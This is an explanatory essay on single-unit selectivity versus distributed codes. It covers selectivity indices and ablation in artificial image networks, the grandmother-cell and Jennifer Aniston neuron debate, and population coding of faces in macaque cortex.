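# Single-neuron selectivity and distributed coding in the explanation of neural networks

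## What selectivity is, and three meanings of importance

A neuron is selective when it responds more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Neuroscientists have recorded selective neurons in animal and human brains for decades, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have found units that respond mainly to pictures of one kind of object, or to text of one emotional tone. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, observe that many studies offer a measure of selectivity as an account of what a network is doing. Such an account needs an argument that a unit's selective responses explain what the network does.

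### Units, activation vectors and directions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, the artificial counterparts of neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last layer gives mostly right answers on a set of examples.

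Many image classifiers are convolutional networks (CNNs), in which a small filter slides across the picture and produces an activation at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a feature map. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) treat each feature map as one unit and average its activity over all positions. Leavitt and Morcos follow the same convention.

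If a layer has three units with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5, its activation vector is the list (0.2, 0, 1.5). This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has three axes, one per unit. Two of the layers in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, have 4,096 units each, so each of these layers represents a picture as a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

A direction is a line through that space. Multiplying each unit's activation by a fixed weight and adding the products gives an input's position along the line. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Other directions can have meanings too. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network. Subtracting the activation vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball, then adding the difference to the vector for an elephant,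 produces a vector close to the one for a pink elephant. The difference is a direction for "pink", and it need not align with any one unit. The units' axes have a special status only where the architecture treats each unit separately, as the ReLU function does.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local codes from distributed codes, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. In a local code, one unit stands for one thing, and a reader can interpret the unit on its own. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

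A red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle are enough to show the difference. Four units can code these objects locally, with one unit per object. Two on-off units can also code them, because they have four joint states, which can be assigned to the objects in more than one way. In the table, 1 means a unit is on and 0 means it is off.

| Object | Four units, local code | Two units, colour and shape | Two units, mixed |
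|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Red circle | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| Blue square | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 |

In the colour-and-shape code, the first unit is on for blue objects and the second for circles. Neither unit represents a particular object, but each has a meaning on its own. In the mixed code, the first unit is still on for blue objects, but the second is on for the red circle and the blue square. The second unit's activation therefore identifies the shape only when the colour is already known.

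"Distributed" covers quite different cases. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A local code, with one unit per item, needs sixteen units. A code with one unit per shape and one per colour needs eight, and each unit still has a plain meaning. Four on-off units can distinguish all sixteen items, since they have 2⁴ = 16 joint states, but identifying any item then requires the states of all four units.

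Plaut and McClelland (2010) also insist, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, that a code is local or distributed only with respect to some set of things. Their example is a model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because a word switches on several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words. By the same reasoning, the colour-and-shape code is distributed with respect to the four objects and local with respect to their properties.

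Sparse codes lie between the extremes, with only a small share of the units active for any one input. The article *Sparse coding* defines the sparseness of a code as that share, averaged over all the items. A hundred units can represent 100 things in a local code, but if two units are active at a time, they can form 4,950 different pairs. Each unit belongs to 99 of those pairs.

A unit in this pair code stays silent for 98 per cent of the things the network can represent. A researcher who tested it on fifty of them would, on average, find one that activated it, and could easily mistake the code for a local one. Much of the dispute over "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for one familiar person, object or word, comes from this difficulty. Plaut and McClelland point out that establishing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on all possible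 things. An experiment can at most estimate sparseness within its sample.

### The class selectivity index

In an image classifier the natural categories are the classes that the network learns to tell apart, and Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience to measure how far a unit favours one of them. They first averaged the unit's activation over all test images of each class. The class with the highest average is the unit's preferred class. Write μ_max for that average and μ_rest for the mean response to all the other classes. Then

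selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that only one class activates, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 for its preferred class and 0.1 for the rest scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Suppose a unit responds at 1 to five of ten classes and at 0 to the other five. Its preferred class has a mean response of 1. Of the nine remaining classes, four have a mean of 1 and five a mean of 0, so their average is 4/9, or about 0.44. The index is (1 − 0.44) / (1 + 0.44), or about 0.38. By this measure the unit is rather unselective, although it splits the classes exactly in half. If the ten classes are equally common, its response carries one bit of information about the class, while the response of a unit that responds to only one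 class, and so has a perfect score of 1, carries less than half a bit.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged the problem that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class, and found qualitatively similar results. They did not examine selectivity for features other than classes, and this limitation is harder to address. A unit that responds to curves wherever they occur may be easy to interpret and still score low, because curves occur in many classes.

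High scores can also mislead. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed a case in which a unit responds to only one image from a large class. The mean for the other classes is then zero, so the index is 1.0, the same as for a unit that responds strongly to every member of the class. They also constructed the reverse case, in which a unit responds strongly to everything but always slightly more to one class. The images that activate it most all come from that class, but the index is only 0.06.

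The real AlexNet units they examined show milder forms of both defects. One unit had an index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. But the 1,241 Monarch images in the test produced activations across the unit's whole range, including zero for 72 of them. Another unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. A unit can have almost equally high indices for two unrelated classes because the index compares the mean for one class with the mean for the other 999, which a second strongly preferred class hardly changes.

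*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines another index. It takes the images that activate a unit most, weights their labels by activation, and measures how far one class dominates. The paper links high values to a local code and low values to a distributed one, but this link holds only with respect to classes. In the colour-and-shape code above, the unit for circles responds to two of the four objects, so it would look "distributed" even though anyone can interpret it on its own.

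### Ablation

A selectivity index describes what a unit responds to. To learn how the rest of the network uses that response, researchers intervene on the unit, most often by ablation. They hold the unit at a constant value for every input and measure how much the network's performance drops. Morcos and colleagues fixed activations without changing the weights, and in convolutional networks they fixed the whole feature map.

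The choice of constant matters because a value that the unit almost never takes in normal operation would disturb the later layers for reasons unrelated to the lost information. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, so they used zero. The same procedure can ablate any direction by removing the part of the activation vector that lies along it. It can also be applied to sets of units, by ablating more and more of them and plotting accuracy against the number removed.

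In the four-object example, ablation and selectivity rank the units differently. In the local code, each unit has an index of 1 with respect to the objects, and silencing one makes the network lose one object out of four. In the colour-and-shape code, each unit has an index of only 0.5, but silencing the unit for circles turns both circles into squares, so the network loses two objects out of four. Silencing a less selective unit does more damage here because each one helps represent more objects.

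### Three claims about importance

"This unit is important" can mean that removing the unit harms the trained network, that the network had to learn units of this kind to perform well, or that activating the unit changes the output in a predictable way. Writers on selective units have moved between these claims rather freely, but each claim needs its own experiment.

Ablation tests only whether removing a neuron harms a network that has already been trained. Leavitt and Morcos stress that the network was trained with that neuron present. Removing a unit from the network with the local code harms its performance, but this gives no reason to think that the task requires object-selective units, because another network can name the same four objects without error using two units, neither of which is specific to any object.

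Finding that an ablation does no harm proves just as little. Suppose a network has two copies of a cat-selective unit, and the next layer answers "cat" if either is active. Removing one copy changes nothing, so a researcher who ablated units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use selectivity for cats. Removing both copies would destroy the network's ability to recognize cats. Leavitt and Morcos give this redundancy as a reason why single ablations can mislead.

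Testing whether networks have to learn selective units requires changing the training. Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding the class selectivity index, averaged over units and layers, to the quantity that training minimises. One coefficient sets how strongly training pushes selectivity up or down, and the resulting networks show how this affects accuracy. Timing may matter too, since a network could depend on selective units early in training and much less at the end. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) therefore computes the same index for a ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier, after every epoch, or pass through the training data.

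To test for control, a researcher switches the unit on and checks whether the output changes as the unit's supposed meaning predicts. The duplicated cat unit passes this test because activating either copy produces the answer "cat", even though removing one copy does no harm. The second unit of the mixed code fails because switching it on makes the network report a circle if the object is red and a square if it is blue. Yet this unit has the same index, 0.5, as the unit for circles in the colour-and-shape code, and ablating either unit causes errors on two of the four objects. Neither the index nor ablation therefore distinguishes a unit that controls the reported shape from one that does not.

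### What a unit of explanation must do

An explanation of a network divides it into parts and says what each part contributes. The parts are useful only if a person can understand them one at a time. This requires what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, which means that the activations break down into features and the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. Otherwise, a person would have to understand the whole network at once. Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that understanding a network through its separate units can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences.

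Besides having a meaning, the part must affect what the network does, so that removing or changing it has the effects the explanation predicts. A unit with a high selectivity index may meet both conditions, but the index does not fully test either one.

The parts do not have to be single units either. Another two-unit code for the four objects could use graded activations: (0, 1) for the red square, (1, 0) for the red circle, (1, 2) for the blue square and (2, 1) for the blue circle. Each unit mixes colour with shape, so neither makes sense alone. But the sum of the two activations is 1 for red objects and 3 for blue ones, and the first minus the second is −1 for squares and 1 for circles. Colour and shape are therefore represented separately, along directions diagonal to the axes. For a later layer that takes weighted sums, this code is as good as one with a unit for each property, and Elhage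 and colleagues state the general result for any code whose features lie at right angles to one another. It is harder for a person to interpret, because a layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 axes but infinitely many directions, and someone has to find the right ones.

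## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and the dispute over grandmother cells

Neuroscientists argued over whether single neurons can explain recognition long before anyone examined the units of large artificial networks. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has dedicated neurons for each familiar perception, such as a known face. He called them gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and proposed that later areas combine simple responses into more complex ones. Because people notice faces and objects rather than lines and edges, Konorski expected the highest areas in this hierarchy to contain neurons for faces and objects.

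The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A fictional Russian neurosurgeon removes every neuron that represents a patient's mother, and the patient loses the concept of her. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. The term became shorthand for an absurd theory in which one cell represents each person and losing that cell erases the person from memory, although Lettvin's story has several thousand cells for one mother and Konorski also assumed more than one neuron per perception.

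Horace Barlow's "neuron doctrine" of 1972 was more moderate. He claimed that few neurons are active at once in the higher sensory areas and that each active neuron carries a lot of information. A perception would depend on a small group of neurons, a "college of cardinals", rather than on one "pontifical" cell. This claim about sparse codes leaves open whether a neuron always represents the same thing or helps to represent several.

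### Recordings from patients with epilepsy

Evidence from human neurons came mostly from patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes in such patients for a week or more to find where the seizures begin, and fine wires at the electrode tips can record individual neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported on 21 recording sessions with eight patients. Clinical needs alone determined where the electrodes went. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and neighbouring structures and is central to forming memories.

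In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. In a second session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response, along with some unrelated pictures. These test sessions used 89 pictures on average and showed about fourteen people or things in several different pictures each. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, while the patient pressed a key to report whether it showed a human face.

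A neuron counted as responding to a picture if, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, its median number of spikes (electrical pulses) was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the baseline average. The wires picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the analysis could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

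The researchers also tested whether a signal depended on the person shown or merely on some detail of one photograph. They measured how well the signal's strength separated all pictures of that person from all other pictures, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. A signal passed if it scored higher for the pictures of the person than for each of 99 randomly chosen sets of the same number of pictures. Fifty-one signals passed, with a median score of 0.94. They made up 39 per cent of the responsive signals and 5 per cent of all those recorded. Thirty-eight were selective for a particular person, and the rest for landmarks, animals or kinds of food.

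The most famous of these neurons was in the left hippocampus of one patient. It fired about five spikes in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly any in response to the other pictures, but it did not respond to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. These stimuli have no obvious visual feature in common. A third signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient thought the building was.

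As *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* explains, researchers could tell from such neurons which person a patient was looking at. Because this code is so insensitive to visual detail, they generally could not tell which picture of the person it was.

Later tests showed that some of these neurons responded to more than one person. The following day, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. A neuron that fired for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda, and another responded to several of the researchers who had been working with the patient. These neurons tended to respond to things that the patient would associate with one another. Visual resemblance cannot explain why one neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, since they do not look alike.

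Of the 51 signals that passed the test in 2005, eight responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of these eight came from groups of neurons, which could contain a separate neuron for each person or object, so only two single neurons clearly responded to both.

### What a hundred pictures imply

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Some neurons responded to two different people or objects, and the researchers pointed out that half an hour is enough to try only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Finding a neuron's only effective stimulus in that time would be a remarkable coincidence, so each neuron probably responds to others too.

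Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), quantified this argument with a larger set of 34 sessions and 1,425 signals, each of which they treated as one neuron. An average session had 42 neurons and 88 pictures. If an adult can recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them, the chance that a given neuron responds to one of the 88 pictured things is 88/20,000, or 0.44 per cent. With 42 neurons, researchers should find a responsive neuron about once in every five sessions. They found 7.9 per session. Thorpe, who is sympathetic to grandmother cells, concedes in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that the hit rate "seems too high".

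To estimate how many things a neuron responds to, let *a* be the share of all things that activate it. A single neuron gives little information about *a*. If it responds to one of 100 pictures, the best estimate of *a* is 1 per cent, but a neuron with only one effective stimulus would give the same result if the session happened to include that stimulus. All the neurons recorded in a session together give more information. If neurons respond independently, the chance that none of the 42 neurons responds to a picture is (1 − *a*)⁴². In the average session, 16.4 of the 88 pictures, or 19 per cent, activated at least one neuron, so (1 − *a*)⁴² is about 0.81 and *a* is about 0.5 per cent.

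Waydo and colleagues did a fuller calculation. They first treated every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, used Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with each session's results, and averaged over the sessions. The mean was 0.54 per cent, or 1.2 per cent with a looser criterion for a response. They concluded that the true share most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

Critics of grandmother cells usually cite two conclusions that follow from this share. If people recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a neuron that responds to 0.54 per cent of them responds to roughly 50 to 150. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, a typical thing activates about five million of them. Under a strictly local code for 20,000 things, *a* would be only 0.005 per cent.

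The calculation assumes that all neurons have the same *a*, and the data give some reason to doubt this. With *a* at 0.54 per cent, the chance that a neuron responds to at least one of 88 pictures is 1 − 0.9946⁸⁸, or 38 per cent, which predicts 15.9 responsive neurons per session. The sessions had half as many, but these neurons together responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted, so each responded to about twice as many as expected. Waydo and colleagues judged the overall agreement very good, given how much sessions varied in size. Still, this is what one would expect if neurons differed widely in selectivity, or if several pictures showed the same person.

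Some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with representing objects, which would make the estimate of *a* too low. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive neurons, the mean rose to 0.9 per cent. But patients saw mostly people and places they knew well, which probably activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones do and so raise the estimate.

Silent neurons are a larger problem, because electrodes detect only neurons that fire. Waydo and colleagues note that in one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of an electrode that typically identifies between one and five. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound, but the true value could be far below it. Suppose there are forty neurons in range for each one identified. A session with 42 recorded neurons then samples about 1,700. Under a strictly local code for 20,000 things, 88 pictures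 would activate 1,700 × 88/20,000, or between seven and eight of them, which is close to the 7.9 that the sessions found. The match is partly luck, because the ratio of forty is a guess for human recordings and the pictures may have shown fewer than 88 different things. But the calculation shows that the figure of 50 to 150 things per neuron depends heavily on what the undetected neurons do.

The conclusion that many neurons respond to each person is much safer. Even a strictly local code that divided a billion neurons equally among 20,000 things would have 50,000 neurons for each. The recordings therefore rule out a single Aniston neuron, but they don't show whether the neurons that respond to her are all copies of one another.

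### Bowers's case for local codes

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, defended grandmother-cell codes in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), arguing against parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of network modelling that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart helped found. In 2010, Plaut and McClelland replied in defence of PDP, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied with *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, which defended their interpretation of the recordings.

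Bowers argued that PDP theories are committed to dense codes, in which many units are active at once and each responds to many unrelated things, so highly selective neurons count against them. Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP has no such commitment, because a network learns whatever code its task requires. If similar inputs need similar outputs, overlapping patterns help the network generalise, and the code becomes dense. Recognising words and faces is different, because two similar faces can belong to people with nothing else in common. Overlap then causes confusion, and training produces a sparser code. But if PDP theories allow any degree of selectivity, the selectivity of a neuron is evidence neither for nor against them.

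Another premise is that a neuron may respond to several things and still code for only one. Bowers illustrated this with the model of reading that has one unit per word. The input "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". The "blue" unit therefore responds to both words but codes only for "blue". On this view, the Aniston neuron could respond weakly to Lisa Kudrow and still code only for Aniston.

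Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers never defined "codes for". They took him to mean where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections of one unit, and removing that unit removes the knowledge. But recordings measure activity, and both local and distributed knowledge can produce activity spread over many neurons. The objection is sound, but it also implies that a neuron's responses to several people cannot prove that knowledge is distributed, just as selective responses cannot prove that it is local.

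Bowers then cited recordings from monkeys and humans. In one monkey study, a single neuron among 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland asked what the other 849 neurons were doing. A defender of local codes would answer that they code for faces outside the experiment, but the selective neuron might also respond to such faces, or to a feature that only one of the 27 faces had. Plaut and McClelland added that much of Bowers's evidence, including the human hippocampal neurons, did not bear directly on a theory of how people recognise things by sight.

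The hippocampal neurons do seem to have a different role. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to encode sensory detail, and suggest that a full memory combines these neurons with others in the neocortex that represent what a person looks or sounds like. If so, even a perfectly selective Aniston neuron would explain only a late stage of recognition, after other neurons have done most of the processing.

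Bowers also tried to answer the sampling argument by suggesting that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all represent the same person. But Plaut and McClelland pointed out that *a* is the share of distinct things a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to only one thing and *a* is at least 0.2 per cent, there can be at most 500 things in total (1/0.002), far fewer than people can recognise. Their reply holds if the estimate of *a* is correct.

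### Tulips and toast

The deepest disagreement was about what the "one thing" in a local code could be. Plaut and McClelland's examples were a tulip in a vase and the piece of toast that Bowers ate on a particular morning. Nobody had seen that piece of toast before, so recognising it as toast must depend on experience with other pieces. A local theory therefore needs units for classes such as "toast". But there are many kinds of bread and many ways of toasting it, and the theory has to stop subdividing the class somewhere. Wherever it stops, a single unit will represent things that a person can tell apart when the difference matters.

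A local theory could give each remembered piece of toast its own unit and let all these units contribute to recognising a new piece. Plaut and McClelland replied that knowledge of toast would then lie in the connections of many units, and so would be distributed.

Bowers answered in 2010 and repeats the answer in a later blog post. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he argues that the theory was only ever about familiar categories. A person needs a neuron for a particular tulip only if they can identify that tulip among others. Otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough, and neurons at lower levels of the visual system account for how the individual flower looks. For the same reason, he rejects experiments that search for grandmother cells with unfamiliar faces, such as Chang and Tsao's study of face neurons in monkeys. Bowers, Martin and Gale develop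 this objection at greater length in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

This answer removes the need for billions of neurons, one for every object a person might see. It is a weaker reply to the argument about toast. If someone compares two slices and prefers the darker one, the toast neuron doesn't help, so the comparison has to use the patterns at the lower levels. The local code then explains how a person names a familiar thing, but distributed codes are needed to explain much of what else the person can do with it.

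Bowers also argues that a brain would use local codes because they can represent two things at once without ambiguity. In the colour-and-shape code with two units, a red circle is (0, 1) and a blue square is (1, 0). Together they produce (1, 1), which is the pattern for a blue circle. In the local code with one unit per object, the two active units still identify both objects.

Bowers (2017) reports that artificial networks learned units selective for single words when they had to hold several words in memory at the same time. In one case, one of 200 hidden units was selective for "cot". Networks that received one word at a time mostly learned distributed codes. But when his group trained a network to match many photographs to each of several people, 16 of its 500 hidden units became selective for one face, although this network also received its inputs one at a time. These experiments support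 both Bowers's claim that training can produce local codes and his critics' claim that the code depends on the task.

Bowers drew a fairly modest conclusion about the brain, that the recordings are compatible with local codes. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, objects that showing something is possible is too weak a standard of success. But showing compatibility is enough to rebut the claim that the recordings have already ruled out local codes.

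### Different meanings of the same words

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman found the distinction between grandmother cells, local codes and distributed codes hard to apply to real data. They argued that the three lie on one continuum, and that researchers should use an index of sparseness to measure where a brain area falls on it. They also doubted that the whole brain uses one kind of code. They wrote that the evidence at the time suggested distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser codes in higher areas.

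Mike Page, another defender of local codes, considers sparseness the wrong thing to measure. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, Page (2017) calls a model local if, for every familiar thing, at least one unit responds to it more strongly than to anything else. The unit may also respond to other things and may have any number of copies, so a local code by this definition need not be sparse.

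| | Local code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and McClelland | One unit for each thing, judged by which units become active | A code with few active units, which may still be distributed |
| Quian Quiroga and Kreiman | A region of a continuum that also includes distributed codes | A code towards the selective end of that continuum |
| Bowers | Each unit codes for one familiar category, even if it responds to others | A kind of distributed code, with few active units that each respond to unrelated things |
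| Page | Every familiar thing has a unit that it activates most strongly | A code with few active units, either local or distributed |

The two sides can therefore agree about a neuron's responses and still classify it differently. Suppose a neuron fires strongly for Aniston and weakly for Kudrow. Bowers and Page can treat it as part of a local code, but under the definition Plaut and McClelland use, a population of such neurons is distributed with respect to the two actresses.

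One could also say the neuron stands for "actresses in *Friends*", which makes it local again, but for a broader category. If researchers may choose the category after seeing the responses, almost any neuron will count as local. Max Coltheart, who took part in the later debate, objected to Bowers's vocabulary on related grounds. A grandmother is one person, not a category, so in his view even a neuron for a very narrow category is not a grandmother cell.

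Page supported his criticism of sparseness indices with a simulation. He took 110 patterns derived from photographs of faces and gave each its own unit, which responded more strongly the closer an input was to that pattern. The network was local by design and identified all 110 patterns correctly, yet its average sparseness index was 0.85. Other researchers regard values above about 0.60 as signs of a very distributed code.

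Page then repeated an analysis that neuroscientists had used as evidence for distributed codes in monkeys. In the monkey research, each additional neuron recorded added between 0.35 and 0.5 bits of information about which face the animal was seeing. Page obtained between 0.23 and 0.4 bits per unit from his local network, even though he always left out the unit for the face on display. The other units still carried information because they responded according to how closely the displayed face resembled their own.

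The simulation shows that neither index can identify a local code. It is a poor model of the human recordings, because its units respond to a large share of all faces, whereas the responsive signals recorded in 2005 showed no response to 97 per cent of the pictures. A model of reading comes closer. Bowers reports that Gubian, Davis and colleagues examined a network with one unit for each of about 30,000 words and found that a unit typically responded to about 50 of them. The unit for "dog", for instance, also responded somewhat to "log", "fog" and "jog". Fifty words out of 30,000 is 0.17 per cent, just under the range that Waydo and colleagues estimated.

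But the extra responses in that network are to words with similar spelling, while those in the hippocampus tend to be to things that are related in the patient's experience. A defender of local codes therefore has to assume that similarity in the hippocampus means association. The two studies also used different criteria, since the word units only had to respond above baseline, while the human neurons had to respond at least five standard deviations above it.

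### Predictions that could separate the codes

In a redundant local code, the neurons for Aniston are copies of one another, so they should all respond to the same other pictures as well. In a sparse distributed code, each of her neurons also responds to many other things, which differ from neuron to neuron. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two codes by comparing what the neurons respond to, but not by counting how many respond to Aniston. If a distributed code assigned neurons at random and each responded to 100 of 20,000 things, two Aniston neurons would on average have less than one other thing in common. The recordings do include suitable pairs. In the sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed, about 4 per cent of the pictures activated at least two neurons. But it is difficult to show enough pictures to reveal what else each neuron responds to. Association also makes the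 codes harder to tell apart, because two neurons in a distributed code might both respond to Kudrow because she is associated with Aniston.

The strength of a neuron's responses also helps show whether it codes for one thing or many. A neuron that codes for one thing should respond most strongly to it and less as stimuli become less similar, while one that helps to represent many things should respond about equally strongly to several unrelated stimuli. Page cites an experiment by Sakai, Naya and Miyashita (1994), who taught monkeys to associate pairs of abstract patterns. Some neurons responded best to the patterns of one pair, and their responses weakened as the researchers altered those patterns step by step. Page takes this as evidence for a local code. The result shows that these neurons were tuned to what the monkeys had learned, but it does not establish that each neuron's response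 had only one peak, because a neuron in a sparse distributed code could have several, one for each thing it helps to represent.

An ablation that damages exactly one thing is weak evidence for a local code when the alternative is a sparse distributed one. The surgery in Lettvin's story, which removes all the neurons for a patient's mother, is an example. Under a local code, it would erase the patient's memory of her and leave memories of everyone else intact. Under a sparse distributed code, each removed neuron also helps to represent many other people. But if every person activates a random 0.5 per cent of the neurons, the surgery removes only about 0.5 per cent of the neurons for anybody else. The patient would hardly notice that loss, so the result would look like evidence for grandmother cells. The surgery might remove a larger share only for people closely associated with the mother.

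*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, a 2025 preprint, emphasises populations of neurons over single cells. It analyses recordings of 721 hippocampal neurons from 24 people who had to remember a picture and pick it out later. The study trained a statistical model to identify which of five categories a picture belonged to from the timing of the neurons' spikes, then examined which neurons the model used. The preprint reports that between 19 and 28 per cent of the neurons contributed nothing to identifying a given category, with wide variation between patients. Most of the recorded neurons therefore carried some information about each category, although each did so only within short stretches of time.

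This counts against a code in which a neuron responds to only one person or object, but it is weaker evidence against the local codes that Bowers and Page defend, whose units also respond to similar things. The experiments also differed in method. In 2005 the researchers searched for strong responses to individual people and found them in a small minority of neurons, whereas the statistical model could combine many weak responses and had to identify only broad categories. A neuron with a strong preference for one animal could still help the model recognise animals in general.

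## Face cells and prefrontal neurons read as a population

Few neurons outside the hippocampus are as easy to describe as the Aniston neuron. A typical face cell in a monkey's visual cortex fires for many different faces. The firing of a typical neuron in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, depends on several aspects of a task at once. Experiments on both kinds of neuron showed that a group of cells can carry precise information that no single cell carries alone.

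### A space of faces

The temporal lobe of a macaque contains several small face patches, areas where cells respond far more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded 205 cells in two monkeys, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch (AM), which seems to be the last stage of face processing in that part of the cortex. Earlier recordings in AM had found cells that responded to only a few individuals, whatever the angle of the head, and researchers had compared these cells to the Aniston neuron.

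To describe any face by numbers, Chang and Tsao took 200 photographs of faces and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points around the eyes and mouth. The landmark positions give the face's shape. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, which left only differences in appearance, such as skin tone. Principal components analysis, which finds the dimensions along which data vary most, reduced these measurements to 25 dimensions of shape and 25 of appearance. Every face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at the origin, and a computer can turn any point near the origin back into a realistic picture. The monkeys saw 2,000 random faces from this space, each three to five times for 150 milliseconds at a time.

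For each cell, Chang and Tsao averaged the faces that had made it fire. The cell's preferred axis is the line from the overall average face through this point. The cell's firing rose steadily from one end of the axis to the other, so its firing rate roughly measured a face's position along it. Cells in the middle patches mostly followed shape, while those in AM mostly followed appearance. These axes lie in the space of faces, where each point is a picture, rather than in activation space, where each point is a state of the cells.

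Suppose faces differed in only two features, x and y, and one cell fired at 10 + 4x + 3y spikes per second. The average face, (0, 0), and the very different face (3, −4) would both produce 10 spikes per second, so this cell could not distinguish them. A second cell that fired at 10 + 3x − 4y would produce 10 for the average face and 35 for the other. The two rates together would identify every face. If the cells fired at 17 and 9, for example, x and y would both have to be 1.

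Chang and Tsao did the same calculation with 50 features and noisy cells. They used the responses to 1,999 faces to fit a linear formula from firing rates to features, used the formula to predict the features of the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. Images drawn from the predicted features closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. With all 205 cells, matching the predicted features against a set of 40 faces identified the right one about 75 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. The cells were recorded one after another in two monkeys, so this accuracy is for a population assembled from separate recordings.

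### Different faces, same response

A response that rises along one axis may also depend on other features. In the main rival to the axis model, the exemplar model, a cell fires most for one particular face and less the further a face is from it in any direction. To distinguish the models, Chang and Tsao measured how firing changed along lines at right angles to a cell's preferred axis, where the exemplar model predicts a peak and the axis model predicts no change. Responses in AM were nearly flat, close to the axis model's prediction.

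This was true even of the cells that responded to very few faces. They fired only for faces near one end of their axis, but differences at right angles to it hardly changed their firing. The axis model explains why some of these cells respond to several faces with no obvious resemblance, since two such faces can have the same position on the cell's axis and differ in everything else.

In a stronger test, the researchers computed a cell's axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 faces that varied along that axis and along one line at right angles to it. Across the 22 cells tested this way, responses varied on average only 8.5 per cent as much along that line as along the axis. The axis model also explained 57 per cent of the variance in responses to 100 faces that were not used to fit it, against 42 per cent for the exemplar model. Half of a cell's trials predicted about 71 per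 cent of the variance in the other half, so the axis model captured roughly four fifths of the variance that any model could explain.

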